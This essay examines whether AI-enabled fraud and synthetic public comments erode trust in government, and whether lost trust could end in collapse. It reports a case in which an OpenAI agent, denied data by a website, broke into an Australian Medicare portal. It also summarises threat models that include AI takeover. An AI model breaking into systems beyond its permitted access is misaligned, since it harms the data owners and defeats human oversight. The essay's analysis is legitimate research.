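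Government controls are probably harder to accept during a wave of AI fraud than during a pandemic. In March 2020 people could see why the government was acting and how staying at home might help. When officials monitor messages to stop fraud, the people whose messages they read can't see the benefit.

### Letters that may have no writer

Officials learn what people want partly from letters, comments and complaints. Writing one used to take effort, so receiving many was evidence that many people cared. In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner argue that AI weakens this evidence, and that officials cannot represent people whose wishes they cannot discern.

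Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023) describes how Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators notice when AI has written a letter. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers had GPT-3, a predecessor of the systems behind ChatGPT, write new letters based on these examples. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators and counted the replies.

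Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to those written by people, with an overall gap of 2 percentage points. Reply rates were nearly the same on guns and health care. The AI's emails got fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was no more than about 4 points. A few emails contained mistakes that revealed the AI had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Current systems would make fewer of these mistakes.

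A reply shows only that someone in the office thought the email worth answering, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote. Some offices were also too trusting, but the loop of mutual distrust begins when officials learn of such results and start to doubt genuine letters. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how awareness of AI-written messages affects political attitudes and behaviour in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*.

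Staff cannot correct for fake letters by doubting every letter equally. If one operator's software wrote 900 of the 1,000 letters an office received, those 900 still carry 90 per cent of the weight after staff discount all 1,000 by the same amount. Staff have to identify which letters came from real constituents to learn what those people think.

Officials can filter out fake responses while the fakes are crude. In October 2023 the British government held a consultation on smoking and vaping that drew 118,756 responses, of which 90,835 came from machines, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* (2026). Officials noticed that these responses repeated the same wording and came at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses, so they removed them. Among the remaining responses, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted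 every response, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent.

In June 2025, southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, Canary Media reports. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything, according to Planning Magazine. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the comments.

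Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 senders were real, and some people may have clicked a button and forgotten about it. But officials may now dismiss the opinions of people who did write, and if the messages were fake, the residents who wanted cleaner air lost because of them.

### When replying costs more than writing

Even honest letters can overwhelm a government office. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), a working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, describes effort as a filter that used to keep public input to an amount staff could read. AI removes the effort for writers, but officials often have a legal duty to read and answer everything they receive. Each person then has reason to write more to be noticed, which makes everyone wait longer.

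Complaints to British local councils used to run to about two pages, and most are now roughly ten times as long, according to the head of an association of council lawyers cited in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). Some cite foreign or nonexistent laws, which staff have to check. The number of freedom-of-information requests to London's transport authority has grown much less, reaching a record 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above the previous peak. Longer documents may therefore burden staff more than additional ones.

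The Estonian municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa could not proceed with its wind-farm plans until it had answered hundreds of apparently AI-generated questions. The municipality's head told ERR News, in *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*, that other work stopped. Someone who wants to stop a project could cause such a delay without breaking the law or lying. But most people who use a chatbot to complain are not attackers, and some have a good case that they could never have put in writing before.

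Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to protect themselves by making forms more complicated, charging for faster service or narrowing their duty to reply. These changes would most hurt people with little time, money or education, who would then have a fair reason to think the state doesn't listen to them. As early signs of this, one British MP's office stopped answering automated "write to your MP" campaigns, and ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* (2026). But a length limit is a mild restriction that may help people whose complaints are short, and the more serious steps in the argument are still forecasts.

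Agencies can also use AI to sort their mail or draft replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that in experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, AI raised constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. A biased sorting system would lower trust, because it would determine whose letters a person reads.

### The Medicare breach as a failure of disclosure

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research public spending on medicine. When a website refused it some of the data, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The direct harm was small, and much of the anger that followed was about how long people took to tell each other about the breach.

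*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents, later released by the Australian government, that show the separate parts of the delay. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Stage, in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | 54 |
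| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency in charge, on 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew, on 19 September | 9 |
| From then until the public announcement, on 24 September | 5 |

An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, and for 54 days neither OpenAI nor the government noticed. OpenAI then spent another month on what it called "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). It reported the intrusion to a public mailbox for security tips, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of that mailbox. He also ordered investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government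 health portal* (2026).

A hearing on the breach was held on 6 October. The documents a senator had requested came out on 23 November and showed that government staff had worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. Citizens learned about the break-in at their own health service only after a company and then their government had known about it, though a few days' silence can be justified because publicising a weakness before anyone has repaired it invites further attacks.

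No published survey shows whether the case lowered Australians' trust, but the case does show how an institution can give people grounds for distrust without losing any personal data. It also gave the government another argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. That law would place controls on AI developers instead of citizens, so this response need not add to the cycle of distrust.

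### What weakens the loop

Kydd and Walter advise governments to counter provocation by pursuing the attackers and sparing everyone else. For AI-enabled attacks, that would mean cutting off a fraud ring's phone numbers before demanding identification from every user. People have less reason to take offence when a government can show it chose the narrower measure.

Independent oversight helps people distinguish useful powers from useless ones. After Snowden's revelations, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. Such findings may lower trust at first because they reveal a mistake,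 but over time they give people better reason to accept the powers that survive scrutiny.

Time limits on emergency powers force a government to justify them again after the panic has passed, but they work only if legislators are willing to let the powers lapse. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and moved several of its powers into ordinary law before ending it in 2017. A time limit would be stricter if renewal required published evidence that the power had worked.

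A duty to disclose would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. Data-breach laws usually place that duty on the organisation that held the data, but the Australian agency did not know about the break-in, so the duty would have to fall on the AI developer as well. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours (the deadline in European data-protection law) of recording the break-in internally, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. This would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed the break-in, so a disclosure duty must be combined with a duty to monitor. Governments also need a contact point that someone monitors at night.

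Synthetic letters call for a different remedy, proof of personhood, which lets someone show that she is a real person and has not already taken part, without giving her name. Steven Adler and colleagues examine such systems in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). In one possible design, an office checks a person's passport once and signs a secret number on her phone. When she comments on a proposal, the phone combines this number with the name of the consultation to produce a code, and proves mathematically that the office signed the number, without revealing it. If she comments again in the same consultation, the same code appears. Her code is different in each consultation, so agencies cannot link her comments across consultations.

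Even an imperfect system of this kind could make floods of comments expensive. An operator who wanted 20,000 comments would need 20,000 people to lend or sell their credentials. At $5 each, that would cost $100,000, compared with almost nothing for software alone. But verified people can still have a chatbot write for them, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, so credentials help count the people who commented but don't measure how much they cared.

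The privacy risks depend on who issues the credential and what else people come to need it for. The issuing office has to keep some record to prevent people from enrolling twice, and thieves or a later government may want that record. People without a passport or phone may be unable to enroll. If websites start requiring the credential for ordinary reading and posting, it becomes another identity check, and people may trust it no more than they trust the government behind it. A careless design meant to restore officials' trust in citizens could therefore raise *y*.

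An agency can avoid some of this by drawing a few hundred residents by lot, verifying only them and asking for their views, instead of inviting everyone to comment. Software cannot volunteer for such a panel, and residents who are not drawn can remain anonymous. The panel cannot replace the right to complain, because a person whose bins have not been collected needs an answer even if she is never drawn.

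## What a society loses when trust falls

The fourth link in the argument is that lost trust reduces cooperation, which political scientists and economists studied for decades before anyone worried about AI. A government that its citizens distrust can still order them to pay a tax or leave a flooded town, but getting them to comply takes more effort, and in an emergency it may not have time to force anyone.

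### Why people pay and obey

Most people who owe tax pay it without ever meeting an inspector. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires payment and the state can punish people who refuse, but *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) explains that taxpayers also pay because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation to it.

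This willingness depends on people expecting the government to honour its promises, decide fairly and provide services, and expecting other people to do their share. In an earlier book, Levi argued that citizens' consent depends on how fair they think both the government and their fellow citizens are. Punishing cheats therefore both deters them and assures honest taxpayers that others are paying too.

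In one example from *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022), English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in high numbers during the two world wars, while French speakers hardly volunteered at all. French speakers generally believed the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared receiving orders in a language that not all of them understood. Many also questioned whether Canada should be fighting, so distrust was not their only reason for not volunteering.

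Even a modest loss of trust can make enforcement much more expensive. Suppose five million people in the invented country owe tax, and each pays willingly only if she trusts the government to keep its side and expects others to pay. If 97 per cent hold the first belief, 98 per cent hold the second, and the two are independent, about 95 per cent pay willingly. The tax office has to pursue the other 250,000 or so. If rumours of widespread evasion lower the second figure to 93 per cent, that number nearly doubles, to about 490,000. A fall in the first figure to 92 per cent would have about the same effect. Inspectors who can handle 50,000 cases a year would then reach one evader in ten instead of one in five, which gives others a reason to stop paying too.

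Batrancea and colleagues tested both motives in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance Across 44 Nations* (2019). They asked 14,509 people how they would behave in an imaginary country whose tax authorities were more or less trustworthy and more or less powerful. Trust and power each raised people's intention to pay, and trust made less difference where the authorities were powerful. Enforcement can thus replace some lost trust, although people may not pay real taxes as readily as they say they would pay imaginary ones.

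Tax audits suggest that trust may matter less than Levi's account implies. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues studied more than 40,000 people in Denmark, one of the world's most trusting countries, and had half of them thoroughly audited. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers and banks reported to the tax office, but substantial on income that people reported themselves. Where employers report wages automatically, a fall in trust would mainly affect what the state collects from the self-employed and cash businesses.

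### Trust and the spread of COVID-19

A government has to rely more on willing cooperation in a pandemic, because employers cannot report whether people wash their hands or stay at home with a cough. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted estimated infection rates for conditions such as the seasons, altitude and national income, then tested which social and political factors were associated with the remaining differences.

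Countries with more trust had fewer infections, and trust between people mattered more than trust in government. The last column of the table shows how many infections the world might have avoided if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust (about the 75th percentile).

| Kind of trust | Variation in infections it explained | Possible reduction in global infections (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
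| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7 to 17.8) |
| Interpersonal trust | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4) |

Neither kind of trust predicted what share of infected people died. This makes sense if trust affects whether people take precautions but not how well hospitals treat them. Standard ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness predicted neither infections nor that share. Among richer countries, those with higher trust also had higher vaccination rates.

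Bollyky and colleagues estimated 433 infections per 1,000 people and 3.4 deaths per 1,000 infections. At those rates, in a world of 7.7 billion people, 12.9 per cent fewer infections would mean roughly 1.5 million fewer deaths, and 40.3 per cent fewer would mean roughly 4.6 million. Either figure exceeds the threshold of a million deaths for a catastrophe. If the relationship between trust and infections is causal, it strongly supports the weak claim, that distrust makes other catastrophes worse.

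The study could not establish that the link between trust and the spread of the virus is causal. It compared whole countries and tested each factor separately because many of them overlap. Countries with low interpersonal trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, either of which could help a virus spread in other ways, such as through crowded housing or jobs without sick pay. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports that higher social trust was also associated with lower mortality within one country. That rules out some national differences as the explanation, but not inequality.

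The 40 per cent figure also corresponds to a far larger change in trust than anyone has attributed to scams or deepfakes. It is based on surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted, and the answers tend to reflect upbringing and long experience. A pensioner who stops answering unknown numbers after a cloned-voice scam may still think well of her neighbours and wear a mask to protect them.

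### Rebuilding after a disaster

Residents who act together can also speed up recovery after a disaster. In *Social, Not Physical, Infrastructure* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared how quickly 39 Tokyo neighbourhoods regained their population after the 1923 earthquake. He used voter turnout and political demonstrations as signs of how readily residents worked together, and these predicted recovery better than damage or economic resources did. However, they measure civic activity rather than trust, and people can demonstrate because they distrust the government.

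After the same earthquake, people also cooperated to kill. False rumours spread within days that Koreans were poisoning wells and starting fires, and neighbourhood vigilante groups, together with soldiers and police, killed thousands of Koreans. The vigilantes trusted one another, but they were acting on a lie. A society can suffer as much from trusting a false message as from trusting nobody.

### Attacks on what everyone knows

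Elections depend on a more specific kind of trust. Citizens of a democracy disagree about taxes and immigration, but most believe that officials count votes honestly and that losers will give up power. Each side also needs to believe that the other side believes this. Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, call such shared beliefs about how the system works common political knowledge, as distinct from contested political knowledge, which covers matters on which people are expected to disagree.

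An attack on common knowledge could lead a party to fight an election result without changing anyone's vote or views on policy. As a simplified example, suppose holding office is worth 100 to a party that has just lost an election. It expects an even chance of winning the next one, so waiting is worth 50. Fighting the result in the streets is worth only 30 after accounting for the risks, so the party concedes. If its leaders become convinced that the next count will be rigged and put their chances at 20 per cent, waiting is worth only 20, and they fight.

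People who still trust an institution can change their behavior because they think others don't. A voter who is sure the count was honest may stock up on food, or support a ban on demonstrations, if she thinks half the country believes the election was stolen.

In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), Farrell and Schneier try to explain why the same disinformation campaigns stabilise Russia but destabilise the United States. Confusion protects an autocrat because his opponents do not know how many others share their views or whom they might rally behind. In a democracy, confusion about the rules gives losers less reason to accept defeat.

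The forged bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from Ireland's presidential election was an attack of this kind, because it made a false claim about who was running rather than about her views. It failed, perhaps because a candidate can easily show that she is still running. An electoral commission would find it harder to prove that nobody tampered with two million ballots, especially if opponents dismiss genuine footage of the count as fake.

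Berlinski and colleagues tested the effect of such accusations in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2023). After the 2018 US midterms, they showed some Americans baseless claims of voter fraud by politicians. People who saw the claims had less confidence in elections, and corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and supporters of Donald Trump, and support for democracy itself did not fall.

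No forgery was involved, and a forger without a following may achieve much less than a party leader. Schneier and Farrell (2018), in *Information Attacks against Democracies*, therefore want governments to consider attacks by insiders just as threatening as the same attacks by foreigners. They also warn, in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, that policymakers need to consider how protective measures affect public beliefs. For example, an electoral commission that advertises its defences against AI every week might convince voters that the count is in danger.

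### Whether trust is falling

Viktor Valgarðsson writes in *Can political trust be rebuilt?* that political trust is "easy to break and difficult to rebuild". He also led the broadest comparison of long-run trends in trust, a 2025 study that combines 3,377 sets of survey results from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In the world's democracies, trust in elected bodies fell after 1990, while trust in the police and the civil service rose.

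| Institution | Estimated change in the share of people who trust it, 1990–2019 |
|---|---|
| Parliament | −8.4 percentage points |
| National government | −7.3 points |
| Civil service | +5.2 points |
| Police | +12.5 points |

Trust in parliament declined in about 36 democracies and rose in only six, including Denmark, Sweden and New Zealand. In most countries it fluctuated without a clear trend. The size of the changes is uncertain, and another statistical method puts the fall for parliaments at about 18 points. Trust in the legal system showed no clear worldwide trend.

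These figures suggest that people have lost confidence in politicians more than in the state as a whole. If so, it would matter who signs the evacuation text in the invented flood. Residents who think the minister is a crook may still leave home when the police or the emergency service tells them to.

Trust in other people follows no common trend either. The share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. Sønderskov and Dinesen's *Danish Exceptionalism* (2014) reports that in Denmark the share rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys 28 countries every year, reported in its 2026 Trust Barometer that about seven in ten people were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone who differed from them in, for example, values or background. That is worrying, but the question is new,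 so the result cannot show a decline.

The newest international figures show no general fall in trust in government. In late 2025, an average of 40 per cent of people across 33 countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43 per cent had little or none, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). In the 29 countries that also took part in 2023, the share with high or moderately high trust went from 40.0 to 40.7 per cent. The police, the courts and the armed forces were the most trusted institutions.

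Trust appears lower in the United States, where only 17 per cent of Americans in September 2025 trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time (Bell, 2025, *Public Trust in Government*, Pew Research Center). The wording of the question matters, though. A spring 2026 survey that used the OECD's question found 27 per cent, about the same as in Latvia, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world*.

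### Whether AI is a cause

AI-enabled attacks cannot have caused most of the decline, because it happened before convincing chatbots reached the public. Average trust in the OECD's surveys held steady between 2023 and 2025, as generative AI spread and reported fraud losses grew. This is strong evidence against a large, uniform effect, but not against a small one. For example, if AI had lowered trust by two points while the end of the post-pandemic surge in inflation raised it by two, the average would not have changed.

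Trust also moved in opposite directions in countries with much the same technology. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose strongly in Korea, Iceland and the United Kingdom and fell in France, Chile and Greece. Politics more plausibly explains differences like these than technology does. In the United States, 35 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans trusted the federal government in May 2024. By September 2025, with a Republican president in office, trust had fallen to 9 per cent among Democrats and risen to 26 per cent among Republicans.

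The economy and the conduct of officials also affect trust. The 2008 financial crisis sharply reduced trust in parliaments and governments, especially in southern Europe. In the OECD's 2025 survey, only 28 per cent of people who named corruption as a top national problem trusted their government. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31 per cent of people feel they have a say in what the government does, and that those who do are much more likely to trust it. Some politicians also encourage distrust deliberately. Levi describes a cycle in which people who campaign against government cut its budget, the government then delivers less, and the public has more reason to distrust it.

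The closest precedent for AI is the mobile internet. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries and compared regions that received fast mobile networks at different times. Approval of the government fell as access spread, but only where the state did not censor the internet. It fell partly because people learned about real corruption. A new technology can therefore lower trust across many countries, though some of that loss may be deserved.

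Their method is hard to repeat for AI because chatbots and image generators became available almost everywhere at once. But scam campaigns reach different regions at different times, so researchers could compare changes in trust between places hit early and places hit late.

Governments may also lose trust through their own use of AI. The OECD's *Trust in government* reports that 52 per cent of people think public agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, but the share who believe governments will protect their data when using AI is 20 points lower. Attackers did not cause that gap, so an AI-related fall in trust would not by itself confirm that attacks are eroding trust.

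### Countries that manage with little trust

A state can survive very low public trust, as Greece did during its debt crisis. The country lost a quarter of its economic output, and unemployment peaked at 27 per cent. In 2012 only 7 per cent of Greeks tended to trust their government, down from more than half in 2004. The state still ran schools, collected taxes and held elections, and power passed peacefully between governments.

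European governments and the International Monetary Fund supported Greece with enormous loans, and membership of the European Union gave its politicians strong reasons to keep to the rules. A disaster that struck every country at once might leave nobody to provide such support. Still, trust fell to 7 per cent in the middle of a depression and Greece did not collapse, so low trust alone is a poor predictor of collapse.

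Some societies have adapted to low trust over generations. Italy has long had widespread tax evasion and low confidence in public institutions, yet it has a rich economy and long life expectancy. People who expect little from the state rely more on relatives, personal contacts and written guarantees. These substitutes take time and money and exclude people without the right connections, but they also limit the effect of another scandal. Survey answers can also mislead. Japan scored lowest of the 28 countries in Edelman's 2025 index of trust in business, government, media and charities, but few people consider it ungovernable.

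China had the highest reported trust. Carter, Carter and Schick tested such answers in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers then gave other people a list of statements and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones, so that no one had to reveal their view of the Party. Some lists had an extra statement about the Party, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it showed how many people supported the Party. Measured this way, support was between 50 and 70 per cent, and even that may be too high. High reported trust therefore doesn't prove that a state could count on willing cooperation in a crisis.

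### Falling fast and recovering

A sudden loss of trust may do more harm than a low level that everyone is used to. A country whose citizens never believed official messages will have other ways to warn them, such as sirens and police who go door to door, while one that relied on text messages may discover during a flood that people no longer believe them. This inference is plausible but lacks a direct test. Researchers could test it by checking whether recent falls in trust predict how countries cope with a shock better than the level of trust does.

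Losing trust in a government is probably less dangerous than losing trust in the elections that can replace it. Two cases suggest that elections can prevent much of the damage when trust in a government falls quickly. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government dropped from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in 1974, through the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and the president resigned under the existing rules. In Greece, the governing socialist party's share of the vote fell from 44 per cent in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012. In both countries, people could remove the leaders they distrusted without replacing the political system.

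Trust has also recovered, sometimes quickly. In Norway, Iceland, Korea, Portugal and the United Kingdom, it fell sharply between 2021 and 2023, then rose sharply over the next two years. American trust rose from 17 per cent in June 1994 to at least 55 per cent in October 2001, helped by economic growth and then by the reaction to the September 11 attacks. It fell again after the invasion of Iraq and the financial crisis, and no Pew reading since 2007 has been above 31 per cent.

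The damage a policy does to people's behaviour can outlast the policy. In 1990 the British government introduced a poll tax, which charged most adults in an area the same amount whatever their income, and many refused to pay. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) found in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* that evasion declined only gradually after a different tax replaced the poll tax in 1993. People who had seen their neighbours get away with not paying had less reason to expect those neighbours to start paying again.

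Trust has been similarly slow to recover in Greece. The economy has grown faster than the euro area's average since the pandemic, and pensions and other services now arrive much sooner, yet trust in the government fell again between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that public perceptions may lag behind improvements. A government that has begun to deserve more trust should therefore plan its next evacuation for people who do not yet believe it, using sirens, local doctors and neighbours who can knock on doors.

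## How accumulated damage could end in collapse

Greece kept holding elections and collecting taxes when only 7 per cent of its people trusted the government. Anyone who expects distrust to end in collapse therefore has to explain what would make a poorly trusted state stop working. This is the fifth link in the argument, and nobody can test it directly because no society has yet collapsed under a long series of AI-enabled attacks. The case for it rests on two philosophers' models, mathematical work on sudden change, and comparisons with states that failed for other reasons.

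### From a small fault to an abrupt change

The accumulative hypothesis draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect each other. Kasirzadeh traces the route to a catastrophe through four steps:

1. A perturbation occurs. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model or a mistaken trade.
2. The disturbance spreads to other systems that depend on the first.
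3. It grows, because other systems build on the faulty output, because a failed part overloads its neighbours, or because the effects return to where they began.
4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

One of her examples, a failure at one power station that spreads through a grid, has precedents. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio electricity company, so its operators did not notice that power lines had touched trees and shut down. Other lines took over the load, became overloaded and shut down too. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

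That blackout went through all four steps in an afternoon, and engineers restored most of the power within two days. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes a slower process, in which AI disrupts the economy, politics and the military over many years, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next. She allows for partial recoveries and draws the path as a zigzag that trends towards greater fragility.

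She compares the accumulated damage from small attacks to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so the comparison holds only if attacks also have lasting effects, such as making people habitually ignore official messages.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, small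 laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Governments and citizens are caught in the loop of surveillance and resistance described earlier.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The table shows what happens next in the scenario and separates the effects of distrust from those of the attack.

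| What happens | Main cause in the scenario | Role of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts across three continents | The cyberattack | None |
| Financial markets collapse | The blackouts, after earlier AI manipulation of markets | None stated |
| Protests and riots | Failing services and economic losses | Turns old divisions into open unrest |
| Efforts to restore order stall | A divided public | Main cause |
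| Countries fail to respond together | Crises at home and broken infrastructure | One cause among several |
| Regional conflicts become larger wars | Desperation and opportunism | Indirect at most |

Distrust contributes to the collapse after the attack, when people who believe different stories about what is happening will not cooperate to restore services. This fits the argument that low trust weakens cooperation. Distrust plays a limited role, though, because it does not cause the attack or make the grids easier to break into.

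The trigger, however, fits the hypothesis poorly. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could start the final cascade once systems are fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is not modest. If the power stayed off for weeks, water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries would fail even in trusting societies, and many people would die. The scenario is therefore a better illustration of the weak claim (distrust makes a catastrophe worse) than of the strong claim (distrust causes one). To illustrate the strong claim, a scenario would need a smaller trigger, such as a two-day blackout in one country.

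New York has had two blackouts of roughly that size, with very different results. In July 1977, during a fiscal crisis and a period of high crime, people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops, and police arrested more than 3,000 people. In August 2003 the city stayed largely calm. The state of a society seems to affect how much disorder a blackout causes, but trust was not the only difference between the two years. The 1977 blackout began after dark and the 2003 one in the afternoon, and by 2003 the city was richer and safer. New York's government survived the 1977 blackout without difficulty, which suggests that a society can be far from collapse even when a shock brings disorder.

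### Harms that make each other worse

A second philosopher, Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines how several AI harms could combine. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. His model consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
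- INTERACTION: together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

His list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Most individual events of these kinds are far from catastrophic. He cites the WannaCry attack of 2017 to show how much a cyberattack can cost, but it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual budget. The model therefore depends heavily on how these harms interact.

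Bales's main argument for that claim is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. He describes four ways in which this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. Ambitious people who cannot join the elite try to overthrow it, alienated people support them, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Dealing with one harm uses up resources needed for another. At its worst, COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity, and repeated disasters can exhaust a society.
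- Rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation and rapid change leave people misinformed or distrustful of reliable sources, so they struggle to agree on what the problem is.

A simple queue shows how exhausted capacity can make combined harms much larger than their sum. Suppose a country's emergency cyber team can resolve ten serious incidents a month on average. If incidents arrive at random at a rate of *a* per month and the team can resolve *s* per month, a standard formula gives the average number of unresolved incidents as *a*/(*s* − *a*). Five break-ins a month alone would leave an average of one unresolved, and 4.5 serious frauds a month alone would leave 0.8. Together, they would bring 9.5 incidents a month and leave an average of 19 unresolved. At ten or more incidents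 a month, the backlog has no stable level.

Distrust appears explicitly only in the last of Bales's four mechanisms. He does not claim that distrust alone would bring down a society, and none of his three routes to existential catastrophe requires public order to break down. In one, a few people, companies or states use AI to gain extreme power and keep it, and a disorganised society fails to stop them. In another, competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can correct the results, which resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The third is an AI takeover, which would be easier in a society that had already given AI systems a lot of power and could not agree on how to respond. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might also be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, and this point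 is the closest to the weak claim about trust.

Bales says he wants to show that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He compares his method to NASA engineers' search for ways a mission could fail. He sets aside AI's benefits, including the possibility that it helps defenders more than attackers. In the example of the cyber team, AI that raised *s* from 10 to 15 would reduce the average backlog from 19 incidents to fewer than two. He also leaves out interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. These omissions are reasonable in a search for dangers, but they mean the model can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

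### How one person can stop a riot

Both models rely on gradual change having a sudden effect. The clearest demonstration of this comes from the sociology of crowds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see rioting before he joined. People with a threshold of zero start riots. Others join only when the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, for example because the police are less likely to arrest any one person in a large crowd.

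In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

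The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds only 0.01 apart. No survey could detect that difference, yet one crowd produces a mass riot and the other a broken window. Average trust may therefore be a poor guide to how close a society is to a breakdown, because the outcome can depend on how people's thresholds are distributed. The example is also encouraging, since one slightly more patient person at the right point in that distribution prevents the whole riot.

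Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small differences between groups, because people do not follow fixed rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity and makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose each of the other 99 people in the second crowd has a 2 per cent chance of joining on impulse. The chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹⁹), and that person fills the gap and sets off everyone else, so the two crowds usually behave alike. In a society whose people sometimes act on impulse, removing one troublemaker may therefore be less likely to keep the peace, because the outcome depends less on any single person.

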